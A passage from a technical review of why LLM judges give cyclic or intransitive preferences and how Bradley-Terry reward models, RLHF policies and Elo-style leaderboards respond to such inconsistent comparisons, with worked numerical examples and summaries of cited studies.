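Random error would explain why Xu and colleagues found more cycles among similar answers, and it could also produce cycles at the rate Gupta and Kumar found in comparisons of summaries.

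A judge can give inconsistent verdicts even without randomness. Brocai and Becker ran their four open-weight judges deterministically, and the judges still gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 29% of triples. Xu and colleagues set GPT-4-Turbo's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero, and its preferences among their most closely matched set of chatbots were cyclic on 23 of 805 instructions.

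Much of what looks like random error may therefore come from the particular pairing of answers. For instance, a phrase in one answer might draw the judge's attention to a mistake in the other and decide a close comparison. These effects vary unpredictably from pair to pair, so a single verdict per pair can't distinguish them from random error. Judging each pair repeatedly can, because random errors average out, while a cycle caused by these effects would persist.

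### Ties and indecision

Brocai and Becker argue that a tie violation can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to score may add up to one large enough to score.

Wang and colleagues trace most of the transitivity violations they found to ties. Their strongest evidence comes from comparing two ways of recording conflicting verdicts. The baseline recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The alternative added up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders and recorded the most probable one. This reduced the share of sets of four answers with a violation by 73% to 81% for the four judges in their main test, e.g. from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o. Both methods used the same judges, so most of the original violations came from the way the baseline turned uncertain verdicts into ties.

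The violations that Wang and colleagues call circular aren't all strict cycles either, because they include mixed triples, which contain a single tie.

Brocai and Becker's correlation of 0.93 between flips and inconsistent triples supports the same conclusion, but it partly results from the study's design, because their judges could produce a tie only through a flip. The correlation also depends heavily on Gemma-3-4B, whose two results lie far from the rest. Without them, it drops to about 0.66 across the other ten combinations of judge and corpus. The association is still clear, but other causes may also contribute.

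### Position bias

Position bias can create a cycle if a judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose A appears before B, B before C, and C before A. A judge that favours the first answer strongly enough will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, regardless of the answers' content.

Showing each pair in both orders equally often removes this kind of cycle. If the judge's underlying preference favours A, A's win rate averaged over the two orders is above 50% however strong the position bias is, so the majority preferences still follow the underlying ordering. A strong bias pushes the average close to 50%, though, which makes ties more likely.

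To test whether position bias accounts for the inconsistency, Xu and colleagues divided the instructions into those where all three of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences stayed the same when the two responses swapped positions and those where at least one did not. The table shows the results for their closest set of chatbots.

| Preferences after a swap | Instructions | Inconsistent, with ties | Inconsistent, without the tie band |
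|---|---|---|---|
| All three unchanged | 217 | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| At least one changed | 588 | 67 (11.4%) | 22 (3.7%) |

In a separate analysis of all 20 chatbots, inconsistency also rose steadily with the size of the position effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, because some inconsistency remains where position made no difference.

Both parts of this conclusion are tentative. Flips occur mostly on close pairs, where noise, ties and quirks also produce inconsistent triples, so the contrast in the table doesn't show that position bias caused the difference. The evidence for another cause in this test comes from only one of the 217 instructions.

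Comparing two ways of handling order gives a better estimate of the causal effect. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over both orders instead of choosing one order at random, inconsistent instructions became 17% to 44% less common. The reduction was smallest for the closest chatbots, where inconsistency was most frequent. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased inconsistency because its preference reversed so often that many averages fell in the tie band.

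Another result suggests that position bias is not the main cause. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning before choosing made it less sensitive to position, and the number of instructions on which all three preferences stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 217 to 301. Yet the number of inconsistent instructions also rose, from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie band. One possible reason is that a judge tends to give its choice a probability near 100% after writing an argument for it. If it chooses different answers in the two orders, the average is close to 50%, and tiny differences decide which answer counts as the winner.

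### Criteria that shift from pair to pair

A judge can also produce a stable cycle by following a simple rule. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) lists the gambles from Tversky's experiment.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
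| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky proposed that people ignore a small difference in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize. The chance differs by only 1/24, or about 4 percentage points, between neighbouring gambles, so a person who follows this rule prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the chance differs by about 17 points between A and E, which is too much to ignore, so the person chooses E.

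The same rule could produce cycles among AI answers. Suppose there are five drafts, each slightly more accurate and slightly longer than the last. A judge that prefers the shorter draft unless it notices a difference in accuracy would prefer each draft to the next, but would prefer the last to the first. If the judge instead called a tie whenever it couldn't see a difference in accuracy, it would produce a tie violation rather than a cycle.

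Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles and similar ones to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in each of six formats, 10 times in each order. The researchers tested whether the choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality that any mixture of rankings must satisfy. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and seven of those involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the format that gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

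This is only weak evidence that language models don't use Tversky's rule. A model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble half the time across the two orders, and so satisfy the triangle inequality without comparing the gambles. The models also saw the chances as numbers, whereas Tversky showed people the chances only as the shaded part of a wheel, so that small differences would be hard to judge.

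Feng and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea, which they call *situational preference*. They argue that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. On the harder set of questions, pair instability fell by 16.1% and order violation by 11.0%, which they see as confirmation.

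Pair instability is a poor test of this explanation because it compares two verdicts on the same pair of answers, given in opposite orders. If a judge's criteria depend only on which answers it is given, changing the order should not change them. The rubric may have reduced flips simply by making the judge reason about the question first. Feng and colleagues also found that more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more consistent without a rubric.

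Order violation is more relevant, but most of it also comes from flips. In Feng and colleagues' main results, flips alone accounted for at least 89% of order violation for every judge. If the same was true here, a 16.1% fall in flips should have reduced order violation by at least 14.3%, even if nothing else improved. It fell by only 11.0%, so other inconsistencies probably increased. Some increase is expected because a judge with fewer flips has more triples where a steady cycle could appear. But the result is no evidence that the rubric reduced cycles.

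Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. The checklist reduced the number of inconsistent instructions only from 68 to 64. Without the tie band, the number stayed at 23. Shifting criteria are still a plausible cause of the few cycles that survive every swap, but neither experiment shows that they cause many cycles.

### Several orderings mixed together

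Votes can form a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections, and the Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785. The smallest example has three raters.

| Rater's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

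Each majority is two votes to one, so a Bradley-Terry fit would give all three answers the same score and predict that each pair splits evenly.

A language model could behave like this on its own if its ranking varied between calls. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the ranking might vary because the model's training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values. They compare a model to a parliament whose members disagree.

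Mixtures of rankings often distort win rates without producing a cycle. If 60% of verdicts follow the ranking A > B > C, 20% follow B > C > A, and 20% follow C > A > B, then A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. All three majorities fit the ranking A > B > C, but the rates violate strong stochastic transitivity. With these three rankings, the majorities form a cycle only if each ranking accounts for less than half of the verdicts.

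The triangle inequality also limits how strong such a cycle can be. The rates of the three preferences can't add up to more than 200%, so their average can't exceed about 67%. A mixture of rankings couldn't explain a judge that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A 90% of the time each.

### A test of any single ordering

Chawla and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that noise around a single ordering isn't enough to explain the cycles. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, with 50 items each. The two factual tasks asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online study of such dilemmas.

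The models chose between the two outputs in every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four prompt wordings. For example, two of the four joke prompts described the model as a comedian.

The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by Borda score.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the win rate for each pair from the gap between the two Borda scores. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls as the gap grows and gives 50% at a gap of zero.
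3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of verdicts, with as many verdicts per pair as in the real data.
4. Compare the mean deficit in the real data, i.e. the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, with the deficits in the simulations.

The real deficit was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

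Chawla and colleagues tested each of the eight combinations of wording and order separately. The deficit was still larger than in the simulations for every model and task with published results. Averaged over the models, the typical excess over the simulations was 6.3 percentage points for the moral dilemmas, 4.1 for half-lives, 2.7 for jokes and 2.3 for cities.

Position and wording therefore can't explain the whole effect, but the option labels might explain part of it. According to the published procedure, each pair received two random letters as labels and kept them in all eight combinations. If a model tends to prefer the letter A to the letter Q, that preference would always help the same item in a pair with those labels, and neither control would remove it. The test rules out only errors that vary independently from one verdict to the next, so it can't distinguish biases like this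 from real preferences.

### How many orderings do models have?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores:

P(A beats B) = sum over k of w_k × (c_k/2 + (1 - c_k)/(1 + exp(-(r_Ak - r_Bk))))

Here w_k is the share of verdicts that follow ordering k, c_k is the chance that the model tosses a coin instead of using that ordering, and r_Ak is A's score in it. The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of orderings, exp(-sum of w_k × ln(w_k)). Two equally common orderings give 2, and a 90:10 split gives about 1.4.

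The first number in each cell below is the effective number of orderings. The second is the excess deficit in percentage points, with wording and order held fixed. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge on a reliable estimate.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 / 7.8 | 4.1 / 2.1 | 1.6* / 2.4 | 3.0 / 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 / 2.6 | 2.0 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
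| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 / 8.6 | 1.0 / 4.1 | 1.0 / 2.8 | 1.0 / 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 / 9.2 | 1.0 / 7.7 | 3.5* / 5.8 | 4.9 / 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* / 3.9 | 4.5 / 5.5 | 1.9 / 3.8 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 / 8.6 | 3.0* / not given | 1.0 / 1.7 | 1.1 / 0.02 |

Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. Chawla and colleagues applied the same method to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found that the largest component, which accounted for 59% of choices, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, which accounted for 26%, favoured doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which resembled the larger human one.

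On the factual tasks, extra orderings look more like confusion than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its most common ordering, but third in two others that together accounted for 41% of its choices.

The mixture also predicted results for pairs left out of the fit, usually at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The largest gains were on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence of real structure on those tasks, because random labels couldn't help predict the result for an unseen pair. The gains were small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the fits found close to one ordering on those tasks, but their own counts go as high as 3.5 orderings for jokes and 4.9 for cities, so some of the extra orderings seem to add little to the predictions.

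A more serious problem is that nine of the 28 fits found essentially one ordering, yet the single-ordering test failed in all nine cases. For example, OLMo 3 7B had one ordering for half-lives but an excess deficit of 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study. The excess averaged 2.9 points in these nine cases and 4.3 points in the others. A mixture of orderings might explain some of the inconsistency, but if the fits are right, it can't explain these nine cases, whereas quirks of particular pairs could.

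The method also doesn't measure whole orderings, because each call produces a verdict on only one pair. Chawla and colleagues infer the orderings from win rates alone, and they acknowledge that errors correlated across pairs could produce the same win rates.

### How far do the explanations compete?

Most of the explanations depend on the two answers being close in quality, so several can be true of the same judge. A clear difference in quality usually decides the verdict, but when the answers are close, the verdict may depend on chance, position, a secondary criterion or whichever ordering the model follows on that call.

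In comparisons of AI answers, close pairs and the way ties are handled probably account for most inconsistent triples. Changing how Wang and colleagues recorded conflicts removed about three quarters of the violations, and GPT-4-Turbo was almost never inconsistent when its verdicts stayed the same after the answers swapped positions. This leaves few inconsistencies that shifting criteria or mixed orderings could explain, at least within a single prompt.

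Value-laden choices show structure that independent noise can't explain, but the contrast with AI answers may be smaller than it looks. Chawla and colleagues' items were descriptions of people, cities, isotopes and jokes that people had written. They also used many verdicts per pair and a measure that detects departures too mild to form a cycle. The same test might also find structure in comparisons of AI answers. In their own results, the excess deficit was larger for half-lives than for jokes, so the structure wasn't confined to value-laden choices.

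A researcher could tell these explanations apart by taking triples that form a cycle in one set of verdicts and collecting many new verdicts on each pair, in both orders and with new labels each time. If noise, ties or position bias caused the cycle, at least one of its three preferences would no longer hold in a majority of the new verdicts. If all three held and their majorities averaged clearly above 67%, a mixture of orderings couldn't explain the cycle either. The remaining explanations would be shifting criteria or a quirk of one of the pairs.

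## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model learn from inconsistent comparisons?

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't reproduce a cycle, whatever caused it. If judges compare every pair equally often and there is enough data, the model ranks answers by Borda score, which is each answer's average win rate against the others. This cancels out many kinds of random error. But the model can rank an answer first when most judges prefer a different one, and training then pushes the language model towards the top-ranked answer.

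### Three answers in a cycle

Suppose A beats B in 70% of verdicts, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these rates best are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and -0.13 for C.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Rate implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

The model ranks A first, although judges preferred C to A in 60% of their comparisons of the two. It also assigns its highest predicted probability to A beating C, the only pair it orders against the majority.

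The answers' total win rates determine the order of their scores. A's win rates add up to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, B's to 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 and C's to 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Dividing each total by the number of opponents, two, gives Borda scores of 55%, 50% and 45%.

The fitted scores lose most of the information in the verdicts. Giving all three answers the same score would produce an average loss of 0.693, and storing a separate win rate for each pair would reduce it to 0.632. The fitted scores reduce it only to 0.689, about 7% of the possible improvement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the term "agreement cost" for the part of the loss that comes from forcing inconsistent win rates into single scores.

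They also argue that a reward model with a more detailed internal representation of the answers can do worse, because it distinguishes more answers and so exposes more cycles. In their experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the agreement cost rose with the level of detail, and total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level.

Cycles alone can't explain that intermediate minimum. A more detailed representation can produce every set of scores that a coarser one can, so its best possible total loss is never higher. In the example, a network that couldn't tell A from C would have to give all three answers the same score, and its loss would be 0.693 instead of 0.689. The minimum more likely comes from incomplete fitting or limited data.

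### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the general result for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues give a short version of the proof in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Hollender and Kraiczy trace the statistical fact to work from 2009 in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

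Write s for the logistic function, and let p be the rate at which A beats B. The average loss on this pair is

loss = -p × ln(s(r_A - r_B)) - (1 - p) × ln(s(r_B - r_A))

Its slope with respect to A's score is s(r_A - r_B) - p, the predicted win rate minus the observed one. At the best fit, the slopes for all of A's opponents must add up to zero:

sum over X of s(r_A - r_X) = sum over X of P(A beats X)

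The model can therefore be wrong about every pair, but each answer's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its observed win rates. In the example, A's predicted rates of 53.3% and 56.7% add up to 110%, as do its observed rates of 70% and 40%.

Suppose A has a higher score than B. The model then predicts that A beats each of the remaining answers more often than B does, and that A wins more than half of their direct comparisons. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and because predicted and observed totals are equal, A's Borda score is higher too. By the same argument, two answers with equal scores have equal totals, so the model's ranking always matches the Borda ranking.

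The proof assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing every pair. Unequal sampling can change the ranking. The proof also assumes that display order has no effect and that the model can give each answer any score.

An answer that wins every comparison would get an infinite score, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds a term to the slope that also rises with the answer's score, so the argument still holds.

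The assumption of unrestricted scores is the least realistic, because a neural network computes the score from features that many answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can't always produce the Borda ranking. It can even score an answer below one that every judge considers worse, according to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different fitting method for these models that contradicts majority verdicts less often. Large reward models are much more flexible, so the Borda result is probably a better guide to them, though not an exact one.

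### An answer can beat every other and still not come first

A reward model can rank options against the majority's preference even when there is no cycle. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, five people rank three colours from best to worst. Two choose red, green, blue, and three choose blue, red, green. Blue therefore beats both red and green by three votes to two.

If an option earns one point each time a person prefers it to another option, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first because everyone prefers it to green, while two people put blue last. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives red a score about 0.31 higher than blue's and predicts that red wins 58% of comparisons with blue, although 60% of people prefer blue to red.

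Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Red is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the choice between red and blue depends on whether green is an option, and hardly anyone would defend that as a principle. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated votes from this population, it almost always answered red, but it answered blue when they removed green from the options.

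*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that near copies of an answer can have the same effect. Adding a copy of C to the cyclic example, with the same win rates against A and B and an even record against C, raises B's total to 1.7 but A's to only 1.5, so B now comes first. A developer who samples several answers from one language model will often get near copies, and these then influence which answer the reward model scores highest.

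Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that the Borda ranking also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who prefer blue pretended to rank red last, red would have 4 points, green 5 and blue 6, so blue would win.

### What happens to the policy

The language model that developers train on these scores is called the policy. They usually add a penalty for moving it too far from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi give the policy that best balances the two:

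new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to A, B and C, assuming that the starting model gives each one a third of the time. The last column shows how often the policy would give answer A if the judges were consistent, with A beating C 84.5% of the time as Bradley-Terry predicts.

| β | A | B | C | A, with consistent judges |
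|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 33% | 29% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 31% | 20% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 20% | 5% | over 99% |
| 0.03 | 99% | 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

The cycle mostly makes training less effective when the penalty is strong, because the score gaps are small. If the penalty is weak, the policy settles on A almost as firmly as it would with consistent judges.

A policy that always answers A would win about 53% of comparisons with the starting model, counting identical answers as half a win. A developer who measured only this win rate would see an improvement. But a policy that always answers C would beat the always-A policy 60% of the time.

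If the three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, the fitted scores are equal and changing the policy can't increase the reward. In practice, sampling error makes the scores slightly unequal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated this with 2,048 comparisons and three equally common colour rankings that together form a cycle. They trained a reward model and then a policy, both from Gemma 2 2B, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy ended up always giving the same colour, green in this run. The dataset had about 680 comparisons per pair, enough to estimate each win rate to within about 4 percentage points, but without a penalty even a tiny difference in reward determines which colour the policy gives.

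Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, even with only two answers, an unpenalised policy switches completely from one to the other when a win rate moves from just below 50% to just above it. A penalty makes the change gradual. This matters for inconsistent judges because a new prompt wording or display order is most likely to move a win rate across 50% when the pair is close.

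Direct preference optimization minimises the same loss, so its implicit rewards follow the same Borda ranking under the same assumptions.

### When does noise average out?

One defence of reward models is that errors in individual verdicts cancel out in a large dataset. This is correct if every verdict has the same chance e of being flipped by mistake. Each win rate then changes in the same way:

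new rate = (1 - 2e) × old rate + e

Flipping a fraction e of the verdicts moves all the Borda scores towards 50% without changing their order, as long as e is below 50%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the totals in the cyclic example go from 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 to 1.08, 1.00 and 0.92, and A's score falls from 0.13 to 0.11.

The error rate can also vary from pair to pair, as it does when judges make more mistakes on close pairs. The reward model still recovers the true ranking if the resulting win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, even if they don't follow the logistic curve. Under that condition, if A ranks above B, A does at least as well as B against every other answer, so A has a higher Borda score and the model ranks it above B.

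Weak stochastic transitivity is not enough to ensure that a reward model will rank answers correctly. In the colour example, blue beats red 60% of the time, red beats green 100% of the time, and blue beats green 60% of the time. There is no cycle, but strong stochastic transitivity requires blue to beat green 100% of the time. A low cycle rate is therefore not enough evidence of correct ranking, and the departures from strong stochastic transitivity that Chawla and colleagues measured are more relevant.

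Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result about how much people value each answer, as opposed to how often they choose it. If the variation in an answer's value across people and occasions has the same distribution for every answer and is independent between answers, the reward model ranks answers by their average value. (They add a mild technical condition that the normal and uniform distributions satisfy.)

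The ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by average value when some answers vary more than others. In one simulation, most answers have a fixed value between 0 and 0.8. The rest have average values between 0.8 and 1, but each is worth twice its average half the time and nothing otherwise. Under the Borda formula, one of these variable answers with an average value of 0.9 gets the same score as a fixed answer worth 0.4. The reward model trained on these comparisons closely followed the Borda scores.

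More data doesn't help here, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher, even though the students who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it.

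Even when errors cancel out, they can take many verdicts to do so. With 100 verdicts on each pair in the cyclic example, B would still score higher than A about one time in five. Datasets often have only one verdict per pair, so the network has to average over similar answers to different prompts. That works if the judges' mistakes are unrelated to anything the network can detect. But if judges tend to overrate long answers, the network will learn to reward length.

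### Position bias

The effect of position bias depends on how the developer orders the answers. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer in a quarter of comparisons, and prefers the better answer 80% of the time in the rest.

| Where the better answer appears | Observed win rate | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 80% | 1.39 |
| Random order | 72.5% | 0.97 |
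| Always first | 85% | 1.73 |
| Always second | 60% | 0.41 |

The second row, for example, averages the better answer's win rates of 85% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average is 72.5%, so the fitted gap is ln(0.725/0.275), or 0.97.

Showing the two answers in random order weakens the signal but doesn't favour either answer. Over many answers it has the same effect as flipping 12.5% of verdicts at random, so the Borda ranking stays the same. The developer needs more data, or a smaller penalty β, to get the same change in the policy.

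Showing the answers in a fixed order is more harmful. If the better answer were always shown second, it would lose most of its comparisons whenever its true win rate was below two thirds, and the reward model would learn to prefer the worse answer.

This could easily happen by accident, for example if a script always puts the new model's answer first and the old model's second. The new model's answer would then win 62.5% of comparisons between equally good answers, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.51. If the two models have recognisable styles, the reward model can learn to reward the new model's style. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.51 turns an even split between two answers into more than 99% for one of them.

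Position bias can distort a reward model's scores more when it doesn't create a cycle. If three equally good answers, A, B and C, each come first in one of their two comparisons, the bias produces a cycle, but their win totals are equal and so are their scores. If the judge always sees them in alphabetical order, the bias gives A a score of 0.34, B 0 and C -0.34, and a test for cycles wouldn't detect it.

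### When the reward model respects majority verdicts

RLHF works well in practice even though its reward models can contradict majority preferences. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to developers usually collecting only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair of answers has exactly one label, an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, and if the labels are all consistent with a ranking, the scores reproduce it.

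This is because every observed win rate is then either 0% or 100%, so an answer's total is its number of wins. An answer that beats all n - 1 others has n - 1 wins, and no other answer can match that. The result allows cycles among the remaining answers, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that such cases exist.

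However, the theorem concerns the labels that a developer collects, which may not match what most people prefer. If each pair in the colour example goes to one randomly chosen person, red is more likely to come first than blue, even though most people prefer blue. Blue beats both other colours only if both of its pairs go to people who prefer blue, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Red comes first 40% of the time, because it always beats green and needs only one favourable label against blue. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal.

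The guarantee is also weaker for a network that learns from many similar prompts, because it effectively pools their single labels into win rates between 0% and 100%, and the Borda result applies again. Having one label per pair therefore explains why a reward model matches its training labels, but not why it would match the majority preference.

Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers with several labels per pair replace them with the majority verdict before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, a method known as the Copeland rule. Blue would come first in the colour example. In the cyclic example, each answer beats one other, so all three would have equal scores.

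Besides the cost of extra labels, the drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. Near-ties can then change the result completely, and judges are least consistent on these pairs. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between current practice and majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling.

### Experiments with inconsistent labels

A direct test would train one reward model on data with cycles and another on the same data with the cycles removed. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closest. Model judges compared ten answers to each question, and the researchers removed the weakest set of preferences they could find that would eliminate every cycle. They used the remaining preferences to pick the top answer, not to train a reward model.

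Removing cycles raised all four judges' average results on five benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. The largest gain was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the share of correct answers chosen by Qwen2-72B rose from 61% to 69%.

Part of this gain may come from the ranking method. Hu and colleagues rank each answer by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of wins. In a cycle, every answer beats every other through some chain, so they all tie, and an arbitrary rule breaks the tie. If the version with cycles used the same method, it was at an unnecessary disadvantage, because a Bradley-Terry fit would have separated many of these answers by their win totals.

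Experiments on reward models have tested wrong or unreliable labels, but not cycles specifically. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength made the reward model substantially worse. Reversing these pairs' labels and retraining improved its performance on validation data. Reversing random labels would have made no difference on average, so most of these labels were probably wrong by the standard of the validation data, and errors this systematic don't average out.

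*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted training pairs by how reliably a reward model learned them, and found that a model trained on the reliable pairs generalised better than one trained on ambiguous or unreliable ones. The reliable pairs are probably also easier, with larger differences in quality, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing two criteria. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training, and how often its scores matched raters' judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

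| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels was worse at each task than the model trained for that task alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute its remaining preference for harmful answers to Borda-style averaging, in which a very helpful answer can score well despite being harmful. The result fits that explanation, but almost any method that combines two criteria into one score would also produce an intermediate result.

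## How do inconsistent verdicts affect Elo-style leaderboards?

When judges' win rates don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a system's rating depends on which opponents it meets, however many votes the leaderboard collects. Comparing every pair equally often removes this dependence but not the cycles in the judges' preferences. On real leaderboards the effect seems to be small, and ranking changes at the top mostly involve systems with nearly equal scores.

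### Ratings depend on who meets whom

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, ask where Elo ratings end up if preferences aren't transitive. Let q_ij be the share of all comparisons that are between systems i and j, and s the logistic function. The ratings stop drifting when, for every system i,

sum over j of q_ij × P(i beats j) = sum over j of q_ij × s(r_i - r_j)

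i.e. when each system wins as often as its rating predicts. Online Elo keeps fluctuating around this point, which is also the Bradley-Terry fit to the same data. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove that exactly one set of ratings satisfies the equation (apart from adding a constant to all of them), as long as a chain of comparisons connects every system to every other. The proof doesn't require transitivity, so a leaderboard always gets an answer.

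They also prove that the answer depends on the q_ij unless the win rates fit Bradley-Terry exactly. If the comparisons form a chain without loops, the fit reproduces every observed win rate, and the gap between two systems is the sum of the log-odds along the path connecting them. When the log-odds around a loop don't sum to zero, a different path gives a different gap.

In the cycle from the previous section, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The table shows the fitted Elo ratings, with B set to zero.

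| How often A meets C, relative to the other two pairs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 147 | 0 | -147 |
| Equally often | 23 | 0 | -23 |
| Twice as often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times as often | -27 | 0 | 27 |
| Almost all comparisons | -35 | 0 | 35 |

The judges' preferences are the same in every row. With equal sampling, the order is A, B, C. When A and C meet ten times as often as the other pairs, the order becomes C, B, A, because most of A's comparisons are then against C, the one opponent that usually beats it. If one pair never meets, A comes first when the missing pair is A and C, B when it is A and B, and C when it is B and C.

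A's lead over C ranges from 294 points to -70, a span of about 365 points. This span equals the sum of the three log-odds around the cycle, converted to Elo points. With three systems, that sum is the most that matchmaking can change the gap between any two ratings. If A instead beat C 84.5% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts, the sum would be zero and every row would show the same ratings.

The proof assumes that matching frequencies stay fixed. Many rating systems use current ratings to choose the next opponents, so matching frequencies and ratings influence each other. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan use their result to explain an earlier finding that ratings in such systems may never converge.

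### A clear order can also come out wrong

Unequal matchmaking can misorder systems even when the judges' preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the row system beats the column system at these rates:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| B | 45% | | 55% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 45% | | 60% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 40% | |

These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A beats B and does at least as well as B against every other model. But if the leaderboard compares only A with C, C with D, and B with D, B's rating is 241 points higher than A's, because B gains from its easy wins over D and A is never compared with D.

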